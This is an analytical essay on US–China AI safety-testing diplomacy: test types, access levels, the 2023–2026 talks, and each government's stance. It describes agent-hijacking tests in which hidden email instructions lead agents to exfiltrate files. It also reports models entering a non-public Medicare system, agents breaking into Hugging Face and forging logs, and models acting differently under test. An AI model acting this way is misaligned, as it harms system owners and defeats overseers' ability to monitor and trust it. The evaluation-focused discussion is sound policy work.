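# AI safety testing between rival states: conditions, definitions and equal rules for companies

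## What a safety test is, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

An AI safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of an AI model in areas where it could cause serious harm. It covers what the model can do, what it does when nobody is steering it, and what a determined user can make it do. Companies test their own models, and since late 2023 several governments have also run tests, mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and each treats leadership in AI as a matter of national power. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The American side has said it expects the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release.

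Testing is awkward for competitors to discuss because a thorough test report on a frontier model describes how good the model is at breaking into computers or helping to design a pathogen, and which tricks get past its defences. Allies can trade such reports with some discomfort, but rivals can also use them as intelligence. Much therefore depends on details that sound technical: what kind of test is run, on whose model, with how much access, and who reads the results.

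### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do. In a hacking test, the testers give the model tools and a simulated computer network with known weaknesses, and record how far it gets. In biology, they may compare its answers with those of specialists, or check whether novices who use the model do better at a laboratory task than novices who have only a search engine. Testers try to remove anything that makes the model hold back, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability.

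Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. To test them, the tester acts as an attacker, rewording or disguising forbidden requests to get the model to answer them. The result is usually the share of harmful requests the model answered or the number of hours an expert needed to get past the safeguards.

Tests of how a model behaves when unsupervised are the newest kind and probably the hardest to do well. The tester gives the model a long task and plenty of freedom, then checks whether it misreports its work, evades monitoring or gains unauthorised access. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) describes a real case of unauthorised access that OpenAI disclosed. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics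 Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. These tests are also difficult because a model may behave differently when something in its surroundings looks like a test.

A model can score high on one of the three measurements and low on another. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a moderately capable one with none. A good safeguard score means much less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, because a skilled user can remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

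### One test, from task to score

Agent hijacking is a useful example of what a safety test covers, partly because the US government has tested both American and Chinese models for it. An agent is a model that acts through software, doing things such as reading email, opening files and making bookings. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding an instruction in material it reads, such as an email. The agent carries out the instruction because it has no reliable way to tell its user's words from a stranger's.

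In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then named, described how it had tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model from the American company Anthropic. The testers used AgentDojo, a free collection of simulated workplaces. The user gives the agent a legitimate job, such as finding a meeting in a mailbox and answering a question about it. The mailbox also contains a planted message with a second, hostile job, such as sending the user's files to an outside address or downloading and running a program. When the agent stops, a script checks what happened in the simulated workplace, such as whether the files were sent, and ignores whatever the agent wrote about its own conduct. Each run scores one if the agent did the hostile job and zero if it did not. The final figure, called the attack success rate, is the share of runs that scored one.

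With the best attack that came with AgentDojo, the rate was 11%. The institute then had red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) write new attacks tailored to the same model, and the rate rose to 81%.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate, from 57% with one attempt at each hostile job to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would succeed practically every time, since 1 − 0.43^25 is 1 to eight decimal places. The rate reached only 80%, so the chances must have differed a lot from job to job, and some hostile jobs hardly ever worked however often the testers tried.

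In September 2025 CAISI published hijacking results for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hostile instructions as agents running on the American frontier models in the comparison. These models are long out of date, but the procedure still fairly represents how the testing works. It also shows why a score is hard to interpret on its own. Both 11% and 81% are correct scores for the same model, and a foreign government that received only one of them would be badly misled.

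### Which version of the model the tester sees

At the lowest level of access, anyone with an account can send requests to a public model and record the answers, but the company can monitor the requests, change the model overnight or close the account. Downloadable weights give a tester far more access. The tester can run the model on private machines, remove its safeguards and retrain it without the developer knowing. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way.

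Pre-release testing needs the developer's help. The company gives outside testers access to the model for a few days or weeks before launch, sometimes without the usual filters so that they can measure its underlying ability. The American and British institutes had this kind of access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Because the results arrive before launch, the company can still fix problems or delay the release.

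A company may also have internal models, which it trains and uses on its own premises, perhaps months before release or with no plan to release them. Outsiders see these only by invitation. The Medicare case involved an internal model, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, and several refuse to serve customers in China. An American institute can therefore examine many of China's best models in depth without asking permission, but a Chinese institute cannot do the same with most of the leading American ones. So it seems that Washington needs Chinese cooperation mainly for models that Chinese companies hold back, while Beijing would gain from almost any access to the strongest American models.

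### The testing bodies, and five degrees of cooperation

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, largely through voluntary agreements with companies. The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of separate Chinese institutions, including universities and laboratories, that represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike CAISI, it is not a single government office with its own testing staff, so the two are not strict counterparts.

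At a minimum, two such bodies can exchange methods. Each side explains how it builds a test, how many attempts it allows and how it scores the answers, without sharing any models or results. This still carries some risk, because a detailed hacking test also describes useful attacks, but each side can decide what to leave out.

A further step is for both sides to test the same model separately and compare results. An open-weight model suits this well because no company has to grant access. The comparison is scientifically useful because it shows how the two sides differ in skill and method, though those differences may be politically embarrassing.

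In a joint test, two or more institutes run the same model by an agreed method, and usually publish together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did this in a pilot in November 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Although their governments are friendly, the institutes started with subjects less sensitive than weapons: general academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether the model made things up when summarising a text.

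Mutual recognition goes beyond research because it has legal effect. One country accepts another's test results for its own purposes, so a company doesn't have to repeat the test. Governments already do this for the security of ordinary computer products through the Common Criteria arrangement, which includes the United States but not China. Recognition requires trust that the foreign laboratory is honest as well as competent.

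Inspection requires the least trust but the most access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors continuously monitored the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The equivalent for AI would be letting foreign officials into a company's data centre or giving them access to its unreleased models, which no two governments do today.

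### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

China made its first commitment on frontier AI alongside the United States at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where it signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and said developers had a strong responsibility for safety testing. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, together with leading AI companies, backed a plan for governments to take part in testing models before release. China was not in that group.

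Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI risk. On 14 May 2024, officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva. Each side explained how it approached AI risk. The Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. The meeting produced no joint statement, work plan or date for another meeting, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

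Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle that did not define "control", set out a way of checking it, or mention testing models.

### The 2026 summits

When Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Two months later, few details had emerged, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chow attributes the renewed interest partly to Anthropic's release in April of Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to growing high-level concern in both countries.

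In early September, the Chinese-language site 华侨网 relayed a Reuters report that China and the United States were planning talks on AI safety risks for the middle of the month, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side (*中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, "Will China and the US hold an AI dialogue soon?", 2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning confirmed only that the two countries were in communication on AI.

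Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI and had gone well, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). At the meeting, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson listed several trade matters on which the two teams had made progress, but about AI said only that a dialogue had taken place and that the two sides would stay in close touch.

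China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism, the standing series of trade talks that had reached its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) includes that qualifier in its text but not in its headline, and some reports wrongly called the talks the first US–China dialogue on AI of any kind. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI") also includes the qualifier, and names He and Bessent as the two leads. Reuters, as relayed by 华侨网, called the talks the first formal bilateral talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. Both the ministry's claim and Reuters' are compatible with the earlier Geneva talks, which took place under Biden and through diplomatic and security officials. Arguably, the more interesting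 change is that the officials who negotiate tariffs now also handle AI risk.

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Later steps have built on these two commitments. Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese version, and a White House fact sheet carried the American one, which uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. The two texts also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

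Neither text mentions safety tests in the passages on AI. The two sides also did not specify which incidents would call for a warning or, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, what kind of notice each would give the other. They agreed to no new limits on AI development, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though it records an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. The analysts it cites still saw value in the working groups, which might keep a dispute from escalating. That assessment seems fair, because although a channel and a standing meeting are easy to set up and easy to let lapse, the two sides would have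 nowhere to discuss testing without them.

In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") gave some hints of what the Chinese side expected next. The article, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries meant to take up specific problems in November. It named three possible lines of work: a common grading of AI risks, rules for which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and a place for AI within wider US–China exchanges that would let other countries be heard. On 8 October, Mao Ning was asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the questioner to "the competent department", Beijing Daily reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*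 ("When will the US–China AI dialogue mechanism hold its first meeting?").

The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, in a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected an exchange of best practices on two subjects: how to test advanced models before companies release them, and how to make sure that people's judgment stays in charge of the technology. Exchanging best practices is the lowest step on the scale of cooperation above. This was an American expectation rather than an agreed agenda. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the arrangement did not list these areas of work.

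### Shenzhen, and the round that was due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Two results of the meeting concern AI, and the public descriptions of both are rather imprecise.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not list them. It is a weak source for such an important claim. It adds that Trump said the two sides shared a strong interest in superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safest to read "minimum guardrails" as a statement of intent.

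The other, described by a named official, concerns military decisions. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version is much broader, since it would rule out a drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle, which the second might well allow. Either version goes beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent's is one side's oral account and he described no way to check compliance.

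The Chinese account of the meeting has a different emphasis. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese news group Caixin, however, put AI at the top of its report, with a headline saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The American and Chinese versions agree on that general principle, but the Shenzhen accounts contain no agreed arrangement for testing models.

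As far as the public record shows, the dialogue round did not take place in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as "set for November" in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), and did not mention any session. By early December neither government had announced one. Officials may have met quietly. Washington may also count Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and the White House had only promised an exchange "by" November. But the leaders' meeting was not the working session on risk grades and reporting rules that Chinese commentary in October had led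 people to expect.

Abiri's argument bears on what such a session should cover. An incident channel is used after something has gone wrong, so the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Pre-release testing is the obvious candidate, and the two governments could have started on it in the November round.

The next fixed occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters expected that meeting to cover final tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce; AI testing was not on its list. The G20 itself also looks unpromising for the subject. The United States has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reports, and The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) cites sources who said American officials had cut down the agenda and were treating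 the summit as a backdrop for the Trump–Xi meeting. Anything on testing that comes out of Miami will more likely come from the two presidents than from the G20's joint text.

Neither government has made public any joint US–China test of an AI model or announced a plan for one. Each side has tested the other's models separately, choosing its own tasks, attacks and scoring method. CAISI has tested Chinese models and published a comparison with American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published risk tests in July 2025 on a range of models, including American ones.

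## Washington's position: exchange testing methods, reject global rules

The Trump administration is willing to compare AI testing methods with China, but it opposes international rules that could limit American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made most of the public case for this position, in interviews and statements since April 2026 and in his speech on 10 November.

### Bessent's case

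Bessent's reasoning starts with the American lead over China, which in April he put at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

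He also thinks the U.S. lead makes talks possible. In May he told CNBC he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On this view, the United States would lose its bargaining position as well as its technical advantage if it slowed down.

A lead does not remove the dangers, though, and a lead of a few months is a reason to talk. If Bessent's estimate is right, a dangerous ability in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one soon. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report of 5 September, cites a source who said Washington was worried about a future Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos. The US government cannot make a Chinese company test such a model,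 but the United States would be safer if the company did.

American models have also caused security incidents. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI startup Hugging Face and forged logs to hide their activity, according to the same report. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, though he did not give an example like this one.

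The final argument for exchanging methods is that it gives away little, because neither side has to hand over models or results. American testers already publish some of their methods, so a careful briefing need not tell Beijing much that is new. In return, Washington might learn how Chinese laboratories check their models. After the New York talks in September, Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

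Washington might also gain influence. In the May interview, Bessent said the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". If Chinese developers adopted American testing methods, they might catch a dangerous ability before release, and American officials would find their results easier to interpret.

The weakest part of this argument is how heavily it relies on the American lead for protection. Being ahead helps against a rival with better tools, but it does nothing to stop an American model from breaking into outside systems by accident, as happened both at Hugging Face and in the Australian Medicare case. The lead may even make such accidents more likely if companies hurry to preserve it. The case for exchanging testing methods, however, would be just as strong if the two countries were level.

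Bessent's language has also changed since May, when he talked about spreading American practices. In November he expected the two sides to "exchange" them. His speech called for a relationship based on balance and reciprocity, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, reports that he quoted the first American consul to China on commerce proceeding "in all cases equal". The speech was mostly about trade and investment, with a small part on AI, and his audience, a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, would have welcomed a friendly tone. Even so, Washington should expect Beijing to ask for the reciprocity he promised.

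It is unclear how far reciprocity would extend. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models and spoke of avoiding "bifurcation of our two systems". He presumably meant a split into two incompatible technical systems. Avoiding such a split usually requires some common standards, which go beyond an exchange of methods. Most of the leading closed models are American, so a serious discussion of them would have to cover how American companies test models that Chinese institutes cannot examine themselves. Bessent has not explained publicly how he would handle that.

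### The proposal that laboratories "police themselves"

According to one anonymous source in the Reuters report of 5 September, the United States had earlier floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

This is thin evidence. Reuters gave no detail on which laboratories would take part, what they would share or who would notice if one of them stopped. The White House declined to comment on the talks, and one of its officials said no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September. (Bessent met He Lifeng on the 20th.) The reported purpose, sharing warnings about cyberattacks, was also narrower than the phrase suggests. Competitors in other industries already share such warnings, and American banks have done so through a common centre since 1999. A laboratory could join a similar scheme for AI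 without letting anyone else test its models.

Even so, the companies would have had trouble trusting each other. The administration was considering asking American laboratories to share security information with Chinese competitors, but the same source said it also wanted to use the talks to raise alleged Chinese distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In June the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic by distilling Anthropic's model Fable to help build its own model K3.

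Judging by the public record, the joint version was not adopted. The published accounts of the New York meeting and the summit texts do not mention it, and the incident channel that the two presidents agreed on runs between governments. No official has said publicly whether Beijing rejected the proposal or Washington never formally made it.

Self-policing returned within weeks, but only for American companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,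 2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary.

The signatories and parts of the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. American negotiators might be able to point to the accord in talks with their Chinese counterparts, but it places no requirements on Chinese companies.

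### Trump on guardrails

Trump's remarks are harder to turn into a policy, partly because he uses "guardrails" and "regulation" to mean several different things. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." In the same post he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compares these remarks with Bessent's offer of an alert system that same week and concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent.

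Trump was about half right about China. Curi and Caputo reported that its foreign ministry had also pushed back that month against American companies' calls to slow down and had warned against "fear-mongering". But Xi had argued in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, which would be a large change from the status quo.

The line about the Justice Department corresponds to a policy in Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. Prosecution punishes people after the damage is done, though it may deter some of them. It is much less useful when a model breaks into a system without being told to, and American prosecutors can rarely reach a defendant in China. An exchange of testing methods could help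 in both of these cases, among others.

By November Trump had softened a little. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology but said its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes a broader statement, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which would cover strict domestic law as well as a treaty. According to China's foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence when he met Xi. He has consistently opposed anything that would slow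 American companies down relative to Chinese ones, but he has not publicly objected to officials comparing notes on tests.

### Offering a rival what the law does not require at home

Washington can consistently exchange testing methods and reject global rules, because a method does not oblige anyone to use it. The United States has often spread technical practices this way. In 2014 its standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risks. Italy later based its national framework on it, although Washington had never required most American companies to follow the original. A good test of whether a model can break into a network would likewise be useful to a Chinese laboratory whether or not American law required it.

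Washington runs into difficulty if it wants more than an exchange of testing methods. If American negotiators ask for an assurance that Chinese companies will test their strongest models for hacking ability before release, the Chinese side can ask what obliges American companies to do the same. Several states have passed safety laws, but very little obliges them at the federal level. Under the June order, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

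American officials could reasonably reply that what companies do matters more than what the law says, and that the leading American laboratories already work with government testers and have now signed the accord. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a later presidential memorandum as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". So it would be unfair to say the administration is offering China something it ignores at home. But companies can end a voluntary practice whenever they find it inconvenient, so Washington cannot promise Beijing that it will continue. An American negotiator would probably not accept a similar promise about Chinese companies.

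Secrecy also limits what Washington could exchange. The June order required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold for special handling. Washington is therefore least able to share the details of its official test for the hazard that worries it most. An exchange would presumably have to rely on less sensitive methods, such as the published hijacking tests.

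Washington can therefore reject global rules and still take part in the modest exchange of testing methods Bessent described in November. The two positions would conflict if the talks moved on to commitments that both sides' companies will run the tests, unless Washington was prepared to make some of its own voluntary arrangements compulsory.

### Who would have to agree in Washington

Bessent leads on China partly because he was already handling the trade talks. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, "are the point guys on China". The Treasury also has its own reasons to address AI risk. In May Bessent said it was working with the 11 largest banks to patch weaknesses in their software, and the June order put the Treasury in charge of setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate such repairs.

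The testers, however, work for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Commerce also decides on exports of advanced chips, as Bessent pointed out in May when CNBC asked him about approvals for Nvidia's H200. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, led the American side in AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, where the United States urged other members to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. The Treasury can therefore arrange a meeting on testing, but it would need Commerce staff to provide any technical content.

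In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. The list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from the Treasury or Commerce. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its announced job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. Trump did not mention talks with China when he described the group. An intelligence chief would probably examine what a test reveals more closely than a trade negotiator would, so Clayton's views could matter a good deal if the exchange became specific. No open quarrel between these offices over testing with China has become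 public so far.

Congress could constrain all of them. In June Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, in an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, so Mast will lose the chair. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though it would still need Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

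A federal testing law would give American negotiators the domestic obligation they now lack. The new majority may still dislike sharing methods with Beijing, since suspicion of China is common in both parties. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in Congress's spending laws, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance. Lawmakers could attach a similar condition to CAISI's budget.

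## Beijing's position: equal standing before common standards

The Chinese government wants countries to share AI safety standards, and it wants an equal part in writing them. It has agreed to discuss AI risks with Washington, but it regards the UN as the main place to make rules, and it objects to safety measures that would hold Chinese companies back. As far as the public record shows, no Chinese official has accepted or rejected Bessent's suggestion that the two sides exchange testing methods.

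### The case for an equal say

Xi (2026) gave the fullest official account of this position in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, published as *Full text*. He called for early-warning and emergency response systems, steps to prevent loss of control over AI, and closer alignment of technical standards. He also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He didn't name the United States, but Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported the remark as a criticism of American curbs on sharing technology.

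Beijing argues that every country should have a say in the rules because every country is exposed to the dangers of AI. Anyone in the world can download a Chinese open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, and an American agent that escapes during a test could end up in a Chinese hospital's network. Neither government can prevent both. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

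Whoever writes a standard can use it to protect a lead. Suppose an international standard required developers to show that users could not remove a model's safeguards. This would be a reasonable requirement, but every open-weight model would fail it, so it would hit Chinese companies much harder than their American competitors. Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, warned against governance that locks in existing technological advantages.

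Statements by some Americans could reasonably make a Chinese official wonder whether American safety proposals were meant to keep China behind. Bessent said in May that he wanted to use AI safeguards to spread American practices and values around the world. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead.

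China also has reason to expect Washington to use test results against Chinese companies. In September 2025, CAISI, a US government institute, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

But a test can serve American interests and still be accurate. Giving China an equal say in CAISI's test would not have made DeepSeek's agents any harder to hijack. The case for equal standing is strongest when it concerns choosing thresholds and deciding what should follow from a bad score, and much weaker as a reason to dismiss a particular result.

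### The foreign ministry in September

Guo spoke on the subject on 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, calls this a sharp rebuke and concludes that Beijing wants to take part as an equal in setting standards.

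Guo's rebuke seems to have been aimed at Amodei's claim that weekend that a Chinese lead in AI would itself be a threat, not at the idea that AI is dangerous. On the day of the rebuke, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, the official catalogue of AI risks. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the new version explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. A day later, Guo himself said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control.

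After Xi's visit to Washington, a reporter asked Guo whether the new US–China dialogue was closer to the American model of governance and marked a change in China's position. Guo avoided choosing between the UN and the dialogue in his answer on 28 September, reported in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said the UN should remain the "main channel" and called the dialogue with Washington "an important pathway" for developing AI for good. He added that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

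This leaves open what the two countries would do with anything they agreed between themselves. They might take a shared testing method to the UN, or simply use it. The ambiguity is probably useful to Beijing, because Chinese officials can work with Washington without seeming to accept that two powers should write the rules for everyone else. It also means that Guo said very little about substance. Bessent had been more specific. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that he suggested future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

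### What Xi's formula would commit China to

Xi has put roughly the same points to Trump twice. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries should keep AI under human control, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. He also said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Xinhua's account of their talks in Shenzhen on 19 November has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination against safety risks and repeated the point about human control.

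Human control is the most promising part for testers, since it would justify checking whether a model evades monitoring or gains access it should not have. The term is also very broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the July speech, that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi has not defined it in his talks with Trump. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described to CNBC the next day. He may still be right, but China did not confirm his version in that account.

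Preventing misuse is narrower. It applies to a criminal who uses a model to write malware, so it would support tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. It does not obviously cover a model that breaks into a computer system without being asked, as happened with the Australian Medicare service. Xi also did not say whose misuse he meant, and governments can misuse AI too.

Translation adds a further difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen meeting uses the phrase "safety risks", while Thorbecke quotes the same line as "security risks". Xi may well have meant both accidents and attacks, but an American negotiator should ask whether he did.

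Taken literally, the formula would oblige China to keep talking, but Chinese companies would not have to test a model before release, show anyone the results or admit a foreign tester. The published American commitments require just as little.

The phrase about not guarding against each other may matter most. Exchanging methods and jointly testing an open-weight model that both sides chose would be compatible with it. Inspection would be hard to reconcile with it, because inspection is meant to check whether the other side is telling the truth.

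### Beijing's preferred venues

China has supported AI testing in principle since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative holds that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress and calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels.

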